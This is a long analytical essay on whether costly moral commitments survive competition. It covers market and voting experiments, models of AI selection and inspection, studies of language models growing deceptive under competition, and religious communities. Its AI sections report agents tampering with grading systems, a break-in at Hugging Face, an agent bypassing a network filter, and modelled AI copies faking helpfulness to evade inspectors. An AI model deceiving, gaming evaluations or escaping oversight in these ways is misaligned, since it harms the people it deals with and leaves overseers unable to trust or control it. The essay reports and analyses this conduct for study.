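A pair bargaining over one mouse can hardly use the last of these excuses, since either of them can save the mouse by refusing. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, made the excuse available to traders. Five buyers and five sellers traded imaginary goods, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. In one market, each person could trade only one unit. In another, each could trade three of the 15 units available. In a third, any trader could trade all 15, so one person's refusal might not save any donation.

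The later trades gave the buyer and seller as little as 20 cents to share. In the third market, 83% of participants still tried to make these trades, compared with 16% in the one-unit market and 32% in the three-unit market. Yet when people decided alone, they valued a €1.50 donation at €1.42 on average.

A few ruthless traders could have produced this result by handling all the trade themselves. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by running the third market with only people whose concern for the donations was close to the median. These groups traded just as much. Participants still rated the trades as socially inappropriate, about as strongly as in the other markets, but they no longer acted on that judgment.

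This is the clearest laboratory example of a moral choice that puts people at a disadvantage without helping anyone. A trader who refuses to trade loses the profit, and the donation disappears anyway. Like the shopkeepers who all want to close on Sundays, these traders might have welcomed a rule binding everyone. They might not have known how many others would support it, because after trading they underestimated how much other participants cared about the donations.

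Ziegler and colleagues also found some moral decline in the one-unit market, compared with people who decided alone the same number of times. The two studies used different comparison groups, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the Zurich result. In Zurich, those who decided without bargaining also chose how much money a second, passive student would receive, so taking the money could look like a favour to that student. In Amsterdam, people who decided alone weighed only their own gain against the donation.

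Markets can also reward good behaviour. Luetge and Rusch give the example of sellers who earn less because they discriminate against some customers. But those customers have money to spend elsewhere, unlike a mouse or a child who needs a vaccine.

### Forty-five experiments on the same question

An experiment with mice might give a different answer from one with vaccines, even if both are well designed. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much the design matters. They invited research teams to design online experiments testing whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs they received. The 45 teams that finished their software took part. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, about 400 to each. Every experiment had a competitive and a non-competitive version.

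The experimental designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores. Those in the competitive version earned a bonus if they reported a higher score than a rival. In another, people competed at moving sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. This is a very small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive version would behave worse than one from the other version about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

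The effect also varied greatly between designs. After allowing for chance differences between samples, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, competition worsened behaviour in seven of the 45 experiments, improved it in two, and had no clear effect in the other 36.

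This spread matters as much as the average, because a team that runs only one design can't tell whether its result would hold under another. Huber and colleagues calculate that even with an unlimited number of participants, the effect in a single design could plausibly lie anywhere from a worsening of 0.415 to an improvement of 0.246. Because of this spread, the average over 45 different contests is also a poor guide for an employer who needs to know what a particular sales contest will do.

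How morally people behaved affected their chance of winning in 26 of the designs, but not in the other 19. Only in the first group could moral people be at a disadvantage in the contest itself. The study found no clear difference between the two groups in how competition affected moral behaviour, but it had little power to detect one. The type of moral behaviour, the presence of prize money and the link between morals and winning together explained only about 6% of the variation in results between designs.

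Even the small average effect is somewhat uncertain. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect when analysed separately. All the participants also competed online against strangers, and people may behave differently towards rivals they know.

### A resource that later groups needed

The people harmed by a market trade are often outsiders to it, and future generations are outsiders to every trade made today. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) presents a game in which later groups of players represent those generations. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for another group of five; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

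When players chose individually, 68% took no more than 10 units, a fair share of the 50 for each of five players. Most pools were still soon empty. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four had a full pool for that group, two for a third and none for a fourth. One greedy player can be enough to empty a pool, because if four people take 10 units and one takes 20, the total is 60, which is more than the 50.

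Hauser and colleagues then had other groups vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and everyone had to take the middle one, the median. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

Voting would have helped even if it had made nobody more willing to take a fair share, because it requires only three of a group's five members to be willing instead of all five. If 68% of people are willing and groups form at random, about 15% of groups have five willing members and about 81% have at least three. In fact, 88% of players chose a fair share when they voted, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take more. At that rate, about 99% of groups have a willing majority. The team left open, in a post on the Practical Ethics blog, whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or gave confidence to those who already did.

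In another version, a vote bound only three of the five players in each group, and the other two took what they liked. If those two take 20 units each, the other three can save the pool only by taking no more than three units each. The team simulated longer games by sampling at random from the players' real decisions. Only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues compare this partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and bans that bind only one country have the same weakness.

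People don't know the exact limits of real fisheries and climates. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) told some of their 415 online participants only that the limit was between 30 and 50 units. Voting still preserved the pool far better than individual choice. But they note that voting can also reduce cooperation, for example when people elect representatives to decide for them.

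### Why winning changes nothing in these games

These experiments measure what people do within an hour or two, for stakes such as €10 or a bonus of at most a dollar. Balmford and colleagues cite research suggesting that the size of the stakes makes little difference in such games, but no participant risks losing a business or a home.

None of these experiments includes selection over generations either. In Hauser's game, a "generation" is a new group of online workers, and a player who takes 20 units has no more successors than one who takes 10. Suppose instead that each type of player filled places in the next group in proportion to its earnings, that greedy players took 20 units and the rest took 10, and that the pool always refilled. Greedy players would rise from 32% of the population to 48% after one generation and 65% after two, when most groups would vote to empty the pool.

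A binding vote would prevent this if people adopted it early enough, because everyone in a group would take the same amount and greed would bring no advantage within it. Restraint could still be a disadvantage against outsiders, depending on who controlled the pool. A series of groups with its own pool would collect 250 units over five generations by taking 50 each time, but only 100 by emptying the pool at once. If a restrained series shared a pool with a greedy one, the greedy series could take everything the other had saved.

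## Models, simulations and company behaviour: AI under competition

None of the experiments on markets and votes ran long enough to show which kinds of participant would multiply. The answer could emerge much sooner with AI systems, because developers replace them every few months to a year and copy the successful ones. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this process would favour AI with few scruples. As Ao and Wu summarise his argument, an AI with discretion can behave responsibly when that is useful and keep its other profitable options, while an AI with firm moral constraints gives those options up. Carlsmith raised the same difficulty for strategy-stealing, since an agent that refuses to lie has fewer strategies available.

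### Selection by customers

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that AI systems evolve more like domestic animals than wild ones. Farmers decide which animals breed and have long preferred docile ones. Developers and customers make similar choices among AI systems. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI could become dangerous if it went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

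Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also thinks selection for usefulness produces servants rather than rivals. Animals must find food and avoid injury to survive, so natural selection has given them drives to do both. A language model doesn't have to keep itself running, because the data centre's staff deal with problems such as power failures. He therefore expects AI to be submissive or sycophantic, which has its own dangers, because chatbots have encouraged some disturbed users' delusions.

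An AI that is useful to a seller may deceive the buyer, just as an obedient guard dog may bite the postman. Selection can also happen among AIs that don't want anything. If one family of models is copied more than another, it becomes more common, whatever the reason.

### Helpfulness as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a case in which selection favours helping humans even though helping slows an AI's growth. Lo and Zhao divide AI into lineages, which are families of systems that share software and training. Each running copy either spends part of its resources on a service to humans, which they call aligned behaviour, or spends everything on making more copies.

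In one illustration, helping takes a tenth of an AI copy's resources. In a normal cycle of training and deployment, an unhelpful copy leaves 2 successors and a helpful one leaves 1.8. But in one cycle out of 20, a failure in the shared software or hardware affects the whole lineage. Humans then restore the helpful copies, which leave 1 successor each, and abandon the unhelpful ones.

Unhelpful copies still leave more successors on average, 1.9 against 1.76. If copies failed independently of one another, the unhelpful lineage would outgrow the helpful one. Because copies fail together, a lineage with no helpful copies disappears at the first failure. A lineage can also have too many helpful copies. After 20 cycles that include one failure, a lineage in which half the copies help is about 40% larger than one in which they all do.

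If humans never make mistakes and the lineage can't restore itself, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

chance of a shared failure ÷ cost of helping

up to a maximum of 100%. Here it is 5% divided by 10%, or half. If failures came once in 100 cycles, it would be only a tenth.

The insurance depends on humans telling helpful copies from unhelpful ones. In this example, Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that selection favours helpfulness only if humans restore at least about 74% of helpful copies and no more than 26% of the others. Making humanity richer in general gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals. If one lineage cures a disease and the healthier population buys more computers for every lineage, the others gain just as much without having helped.

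Humans could also reward helpful copies in normal times. If they directed 90% of their rewards correctly, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal output would make up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection would favour a lineage in which every copy helps. Because this help depends on trade, it gives an AI no reason to look after animals, or people with nothing to offer, unless those who control the rewards insist on it.

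### How the insurance lapses

A lineage that can repair itself depends less on human goodwill. In the same example, even perfect human judgment cannot sustain any helpfulness once a lineage can restore about 53% as many copies as humans would. If this ability takes resources, the shift away from helpfulness can be abrupt. Diverting a tenth of its resources to humans gives each copy one successor after a failure. If the same tenth spent on backup systems gave slightly more, selection would favour putting all the resources used for insurance into backups.

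Growth in the AI population can weaken the bond even without new technology. Suppose human engineers can restore only a fixed number of copies after each failure. As the population grows, each copy gets a smaller share of that help, while its own ability to recover stays the same. If the population can keep growing without humans, helpfulness eventually disappears.

People may also stop working out which systems deserve help, because this takes effort and the benefits go to everyone, including people who made no effort. In the model, careful people therefore leave fewer descendants than careless ones and slowly disappear. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, carefulness can spread, but only once enough people already practise it.

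This free-riding seems easier to reduce than the model implies. People can agree to pay an inspector of AI systems out of taxes, much as the Sunday shopkeepers could agree to close, so inspection does not have to depend on an inherited habit. Lo and Zhao acknowledge leaving out such institutions.

Direct punishment can fail by being too light or too severe. In another of their examples, helping takes 10% of a copy's output, faking helpfulness takes 15%, escaping inspection takes 20%, and inspectors misjudge one copy in ten. Genuine helpfulness wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's successors. Below that range, openly selfish copies do best. Above it, fakers do best, because inspectors sometimes punish genuinely helpful copies by mistake but never catch fakers.

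In the model, faking is a type that selection can favour even if no system plans to deceive, but AI systems have already tried to subvert their evaluations. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which much of the activity of about 1,200 agents was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

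Even if human control succeeds, its effects may mostly disappear after it ends. Suppose humans stop favouring helpful copies, and a fully helpful lineage then shrinks by 5% per cycle relative to a selfish one. After 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation, its relative size would have fallen by about 92%.

### Enough help for humans to survive

Selection can preserve some helpfulness in AIs and still leave humans worse off every year. Suppose each helpful copy of an AI adds twice as much to human population growth as each unhelpful copy subtracts. Once AI activity outweighs everything else that affects human numbers, the human population shrinks unless at least a third of copies are helpful. If AI lineages grow fastest when a fifth of their copies are helpful, competition will hold the share near a fifth, and the human population will shrink.

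When AI can grow without humans, the result may depend on luck. More people can repair more AI systems, which makes it more worthwhile for AI to help people, and that help lets the human population grow. The same process can run in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories from one starting point, varying only the timing of AI failures, and humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of them. In one history, AI failed five times during the first human generation, which gave the human population time to grow. In another, AI failed only once, and the human population declined towards zero.

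In the model, an AI population that can't restore itself at all never drives humans to extinction. As humans decline, they repair the AI population less, so each failure destroys more of it and humans recover.

All these thresholds depend on quantities nobody has measured, and Lo and Zhao do not offer them as forecasts. Much of the analysis assumes that AI populations switch immediately to whatever behaviour grows fastest. When Lo and Zhao simulated the adjustment after human control ended, with 50 AI generations to each human one, it typically took 12 to 45 human generations. An AI population could therefore look helpful for centuries before selection made it mostly selfish.

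### An AI that can only cooperate

A moral constraint can also attract users to an AI. In Ao and Wu's model of AI agents that can only cooperate, the constraint makes a user's promise believable, as a blush does in Frank's theory. Suppose a third of people are willing to cooperate with others who do. Without AI agents, they can't recognise one another, so with the payoffs of Millidge's two traders, everyone cheats and earns 1.

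Once the agents are available, three in five of the willing people use one. Willing people then earn 1.16 on average, while selfish people earn 1.8 because they can cheat anyone whose agent must cooperate. Both groups are better off than before, but the willing become a smaller share of the population. In this model, the constraint is useful to those who choose it, but the constrained AI loses its users because it helps selfish people multiply.

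With a perfect agent, the decline stops when one person in six (about 17%) is still willing. Faults in the technology change that point. If people can see what kind of agent they face only 80% of the time, the constraint attracts fewer users and the decline stops earlier, at about 21%. If the constraint fails one time in ten, users sometimes get the chance to cheat, which makes the agent more attractive, so people keep using it until only about 15.5% are willing.

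Even the freedom to refuse unconstrained users doesn't always stop the decline. Ao and Wu show that selfish people still do better in some of the possible stable patterns of behaviour. A marketplace that admitted only constrained agents could rule those patterns out, at least among its own traders.

### Training AI to win over an audience

Experiments with real language models test a narrower question, whether training them to win makes them less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. A third language model simulated twenty readers, who chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the writing model on the winner. In a variant, the writing model also learned to predict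 the readers' comments.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

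The social media figures are the only set that comes from a single trained model. The sales gain comes from one trained version of Llama and the rise in deception from another. The election figures combine the gain measured in Llama with the misconduct measured in Qwen. The table gives matched results for the variant that used readers' comments.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged as false or misleading, before training | After training |
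|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales result is very weak. The rise from 2.28% to 2.60% amounts to about one more misleading pitch in 300. The figures average three runs of an automated checker, and in two of them the checker flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is large and consistent across all three runs, but Llama became more popular on the same task while making fewer false claims.

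El and Zou also repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Populism and misleading sales claims still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So the direction of the effect depends partly on the audience, much as the effect of competition on people varied across the 45 experiments. The study had no comparison group of models that received similar training without competing, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from competition.

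Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They didn't receive the products, so they couldn't find out that a watch case was made of a different material than the pitch claimed, then leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that real users who know more and punish invented claims might reduce the problem.

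### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let AI agents learn from a contest without retraining. In each of 50 scenarios, agents competed for a client's contract, and each had a private description of its real abilities. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Another model, GPT-4o, played the client and checked the bids for lies.

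When the instructions did not mention deception, the agents won 2% to 10% of contracts before the revision and 20% to 48% after it. The share of their turns that contained a falsehood rose for all six models. For GPT-5, it rose from 64% to 78%. But competition can't have introduced the lying, because agents had told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything.

Gemini won every contract after the researchers steered its revision towards honesty. It still made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for unsteered agents, but it made them in fewer turns. The experiment therefore compares different ways of lying more than it compares lying with honesty.

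The evidence that deception transfers better to new situations is also thin. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies from deception-guided revision, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won about two thirds of the time. A single revision can't establish Ying and colleagues' claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals can't displace once it is common.

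The client also chose a bidder based only on the bidder's statements and never found out whether it could do the work. Cheats do well in any market where buyers don't check sellers' claims and don't come back. Both AI experiments resemble such a market, so they provide little evidence about firms that depend on repeat customers. They also measure honesty rather than care, since no agent had to give up anything to help someone who could not return the favour.

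### Pledges and pauses in 2026

AI companies also make commitments that can put them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A lead is a form of slack, so the new policy makes restraint depend on slack.

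Later in the year, two companies acted in ways that fit that rule less neatly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

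OpenAI paused work again in September 2026 after an agent bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

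OpenAI did not have a clear lead at the time. In early September, OpenAI's best released model shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability with 53 points, but by the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. This is some evidence that a company can hold back without being ahead. OpenAI may still have believed that its unreleased models were better, and the index would not show that.

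A pause after a break-in may also serve the company's own interests. Customers don't want software that attacks strangers, and a senator had already opened an inquiry into the July incident. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a loss to protect people who can't harm it in return. They were also recent or short. The September pause did not keep every model of that generation from the public for long, since a draft by Lo and Zhao dated 18 November lists ChatGPT 6.1, though not Astra, among the tools they used.

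AI companies have been more willing to promise inspections than to promise to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Slowing down would wait for an agreement, just as the shopkeepers waited for one before closing on Sundays.

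Such an agreement would also need to include companies that don't want to slow down. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed a model itself. Six technology companies, including Meta, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but because it is voluntary, a company that breaks it would lose little beyond its reputation.

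## Population records of costly religious communities

The AI companies' pledges were recent and easy to drop, but some religious communities have kept demanding rules for centuries while living among people who don't follow those rules. Their members give up income, schooling, machines or sex. Censuses and family directories record how their populations changed, so these communities are the nearest thing to a long-running experiment on values that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage. The experiment is imperfect because nobody assigned people to the groups at random, and historians know more about sects that lasted than about those that soon broke up.

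### Births, retention and converts

Three quantities determine how much a community grows in a generation:

next generation per present member = children per adult × share of children who stay + converts per adult

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, travel by horse and buggy and usually leave school at about fourteen. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) reports that Amish women have just over six children on average, or about three per adult. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* reports that at least 85% of children join the church as young adults and that few outsiders convert. At these rates, 100 Amish adults leave about 255 in the next generation (100 × 3 × 0.85).

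If a generation lasts 30 years, this amounts to growth of 3.2% a year. The recorded population grew at almost exactly that rate, from about 318,000 in 2017 to 421,200 in June 2026. At that rate, it doubles every 22 years. It grew only 2.5% over the last year, which would mean doubling every 28 years, but an estimate for a single year may be wrong.

The table compares the Amish with the celibate Shakers and with two imaginary groups whose women have the American average of 1.66 children.

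| Group | Children per adult | Share who stay | Next generation per 100 members, without converts | Converts needed to stay level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 3 | 85% | 255 | 0 |
| Average fertility, nobody leaves | 0.83 | 100% | 83 | 17 |
| Average fertility, Amish retention | 0.83 | 85% | 71 | 29 |
| Shakers | 0 | – | 0 | 100 |

Almost two thirds of Amish children could leave the community without its population shrinking. Income affects a community's size only if it changes births, retention or conversion. A community can therefore grow faster than its neighbours while falling behind them in wealth and schooling.

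### The Shakers' search for recruits

Ann Lee, the founder of the Shakers, brought them from England to New York in 1774. They have had to recruit every new member from outside the group. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Shakers Timeline* puts their peak at around 4,500 people in more than twenty villages in the mid-1800s. If the typical convert stayed for 40 years, the Shakers needed about 112 lasting recruits a year to stay at that size.

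Such recruits were rare. The journalist Charles Nordhoff, who visited the Shaker village at Alfred, Maine, in the 1870s, reported that few people applied and that no more than one applicant in ten "makes a good Shaker" (account reproduced by Sacred Texts). If that ratio held everywhere, 112 recruits would have required more than 1,100 applicants a year. The villages also raised orphans and the children of poor families, but most of these children left when they grew up.

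Deseret News' *The last Shakers* reports that there were fewer than 1,000 Shakers by 1900 and 92 by 1936. A federal census of religious bodies, which American Religious Ecologies reproduces, counted 192 Shakers in 1926, 26 of them men.

The Shakers declined because too few people wanted to live as they did, not because they farmed poorly. Coşgel (2021), in *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes*, writes that Shaker farms were as productive as nearby family farms and larger commercial ones. The Shakers also made a living despite holding property in common, which might seem an economic handicap.

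June Carpenter, who joined the Shakers in 1989, died in November 2026 at Sabbathday Lake in Maine, their last active village. Three people remain there: Arnold Hadd; April Baxter, who joined in 2025; and Mac Imes, a novice who came in 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine*, 2026). Baxter had previously lived in a convent (Maine Public, 2025). If one recruit arrived each year and stayed for 30 years, the village would eventually have about 30 members. A celibate community can last at that size as long as other people keep having children and a few of those children want to join.

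The Shakers' buildings and furniture have found more supporters than their way of life, which required members to give up sex and private property. Hancock Shaker Village, a museum in a former commune in Massachusetts, more than doubled its endowment in three years under its departing director, according to WAMC's *Hancock Shaker Village CEO on departure, legacy* (2026).

### Why a church might demand useless sacrifices

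The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that some strict rules strengthen a church by driving away people who would contribute little. Much of what a congregation offers, such as good singing or help in illness, depends on how much the other members contribute. Someone who contributes little can still enjoy these benefits, and the congregation can't easily measure sincerity or effort.

Suppose each member of a church gains 2 units of benefit a week for every hour the average member gives. Committed members give ten hours and casual members give two. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is six hours and everyone gains 12 units. The church then bans the theatre, fashionable clothes and most friendships with outsiders. Committed members rarely cared for these things and lose 5 units, but casual members would lose 22.

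The casual members leave, because even 20 units from a fully committed congregation would not make up for a loss of 22. The average rises to ten hours, and each committed member is left with 20 units minus 5, or 15, which is more than before, although the ban itself produces nothing. Iannaccone also expected those who stayed to give more time to the church, since they had fewer other ways to spend it.

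The theory works best for strict sects and, as Makowsky points out in *A Theory of Liberal Churches* (2010), less well for groups that ask for moderate sacrifice, as many churches do. Sacrifice may also work by persuading onlookers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich links costly displays to deep commitment to a group's beliefs, and argues that people learn more readily from someone whose actions would make little sense unless he believed what he preached. Children who watch their parents give up a car for their faith may take the faith more seriously.

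In a community that grows mainly through births, strictness may matter most when children decide whether to leave. An Amish teenager with eight years of schooling and few friends outside the church has fewer good alternatives than a graduate. High retention therefore partly reflects how hard it is to leave, not only how much members like the life.

### Eighty-three American communes

Nineteenth-century American communes all had to get people to work for the common good. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected historical records on 83 of them to test whether strict rules helped. They counted the demands each commune made on its members, such as giving up property, alcohol, certain foods, sex or contact with outsiders.

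The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones. Among religious communes, those that demanded more tended to last longer, but there was no such pattern among secular communes. One possible reason is that members of a secular commune can ask what a rule achieves and drop it if it achieves too little, whereas believers who think God forbade meat cannot test whether he did.

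The pattern could arise even if the rules did nothing. If every commune added one rule every four years and communes failed purely by chance, one that lasted 40 years would have ten more rules than one that failed at the start. Communes that lasted also left more letters, constitutions and visitors' reports, so historians know of more of their rules. And people who are willing to give up alcohol and property may be unusually good at living together, whatever the rules.

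In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker tested whether religion itself helps communes survive. They cite an older comparison in which 63% of religious communes lasted ten years but only 17% of secular ones did. Such comparisons leave out other differences between communes, so they followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 and controlled for several of these differences. Religion then had no significant direct effect on survival. Communes were more likely to survive if they had more members, owned their land or had already lasted a long time.

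Religion might still help indirectly, for example by attracting more members or persuading them to give their savings to buy land. The two studies also covered different factors, the number of costly demands in one and religion in the other. Together they give Iannaccone's theory some support, but not enough to conclude that a failing commune could save itself by adding a costly demand, such as a ban on tobacco.

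### Large families and changing rules

The Amish mostly pay for their own way of life. They run farms and small businesses, help one another rebuild after fires and share medical bills, including those of disabled children who will never be able to repay the help. This care goes mainly to members' families. The surrounding society supports the Amish with legal exemptions. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from military service, from the requirement to attend school until sixteen and from Social Security, the American public pension system, which the Amish neither pay into nor collect from.

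The Amish have kept large families more consistently than they have kept other customs. Stone and colleagues identified probable Amish households in national surveys from 2000 to 2021 by whether they spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect, at home. Only 37% of people in these households lived on farms, and 44% had no telephone at home. These figures show that a household can keep the language and a large family without farming. They don't measure how far the Amish have moved from older rules, because some speakers of the dialect are not Amish and many Amish groups have always allowed some telephones.

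Competition may also occur within the Amish population. Stone and colleagues found modest signs of birth control in the broader samples but none among speakers of the dialect who lived on farms without telephones. At the birth rates they recorded, a woman married throughout her reproductive years would have about 11 children in that strict group, compared with about 8 among all speakers. The strict sample was small, but if the difference is real and retention is similar, the strictest churches will make up a growing share of the Amish, and competition will favour their more demanding rules.

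Hutterite families shrank during the twentieth century. Married women born up to the early 1900s had about ten children on average, according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, and around 1950 the population was growing by about 4% a year. Later studies found that Hutterite women were marrying at older ages and that some were using birth control or being sterilized. By the end of the century, typical families had perhaps five or six children.

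Even five children per woman and 85% retention would more than double the population each generation. When a colony grows too large, it buys land and equipment for a new one, so smaller families also reduce a large expense. *Transmission and prevention of influenza in Hutterites* describes 30,665 Hutterites living in 341 Canadian colonies and gives the usual size of a colony as 90 to 100 people. Members own property in common and eat together, and they have kept this economic sharing, which looks like a handicap, while partly giving up their famously high birth rate.

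### Study, subsidy and the draft in Israel

Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, grow at least as fast as the Amish but rely much more on their neighbours. Many Haredi men spend years studying religious texts full time in seminaries called yeshivas while their families live on little money. In a 2000 paper, the economist Eli Berman asked why they study for so long. Part of the reason is that Israel let students postpone military service, but many kept studying after they had little service left to avoid.

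Berman used Iannaccone's theory to explain the rest. Haredi communities offer charity, interest-free loans and help in illness, and a man shows he is committed enough to deserve them by studying for years. State support for students can lengthen the study required. Suppose a man must give up 10 units of income before his neighbours trust his commitment, and each year of study loses him 2 units, so he has to study for five years. If the state pays him 1 unit a year, he gives up only 1 unit a year and has to study for ten. The subsidy leaves him no richer, and the country loses five more years of his work.

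The Israel Democracy Institute estimated that Israel had about 1.39 million Haredim in 2024, nearly 14% of its population. It put their fertility at about 6.4 children per woman, down from about 7.5 two decades earlier. If they retained members at the Amish rate, the growth formula would give about 270 members in the next generation for every 100 today. Just over half of Haredi men had jobs, compared with about four fifths of the women, so wives' wages cover much of the cost of the men's study. Taxpayers cover much of the rest, and much of the military service falls to other families.

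That arrangement is harder to sustain as the community grows. In 2024 there were about six other Israelis for every Haredi. If the Haredi population grew by 4% a year and the rest of the population by 1.5%, that ratio would fall to two to one in about 45 years. Each non-Haredi Israeli would then have to contribute three times as much to fund the same transfer per Haredi.

In June 2024, during the war in Gaza, Israel's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had no legal basis for exempting yeshiva students from the draft. The two main Haredi parties left the government in July 2025 over its failure to pass a new exemption, and parliament had not passed one by the end of that year. The dispute is over whether the rest of Israeli society will keep protecting a way of life that was easier to support when few people followed it.

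### What the kibbutzim gave up

Members of the kibbutzim, Israel's mostly secular communes, worked at different jobs but shared their income roughly equally. This helped those with low earning power and gave the most productive a reason to leave. In a series of papers and in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economic historian Ran Abramitzky found that members with more education and skills were more likely to leave, and that richer kibbutzim kept more of their equal sharing.

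Shared wealth helped kibbutzim keep their most productive members, because anyone who left lost their share. Suppose half the members could earn 140 units a year in the city and half could earn 60. If the kibbutz shares the same total equally, each gets 100, and those who could earn 140 would leave if pay were all that mattered. But if common property such as houses and a factory gives each member another 45 units, staying is worth 145. If a debt crisis cuts that benefit to 20, staying is worth only 120 and the most productive members leave. Average pay then falls for those who remain, which gives the next most productive a reason to leave too.

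A crisis of this kind hit many kibbutzim in the 1980s, and the government and banks eventually wrote off part of their debts. By the early 2010s, about three quarters had moved away from full equality and let members' incomes depend at least partly on what they earned. Most kept some support for weaker members. Many kibbutzim grew again after giving up much of the equality that had set them apart.

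Factors other than religious belief could also have kept productive members from leaving. Abramitzky stresses the early members' idealism, the screening of applicants, and common property. Members found it hard to pass their idealism on to children who had not chosen the life, whereas the Amish lose only about one child in seven.

### Monks and their brothers

Celibacy keeps a person from having children, but its effect on the size of their family depends on what their relatives gain. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, surveyed 530 households of Tibetan Buddhist farmers and herders in western China. Parents there used to send some sons to a monastery between the ages of seven and ten. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that as many as one boy in seven once became a monk.

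Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks. Their wives had their first child about 1.3 years earlier than other women. A monk doesn't compete with his brothers for land, animals or the money needed to marry. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one.

The team also built a kinship model, similar to Hamilton's rule, in which selection can favour sending a minority of sons to a monastery if this helps their brothers enough, but only if parents make the decision. A boy is more closely related to his own future children than to his brother's, while his parents are equally related to all their grandchildren. So the practice can benefit a family partly by imposing the loss on a child too young to refuse.

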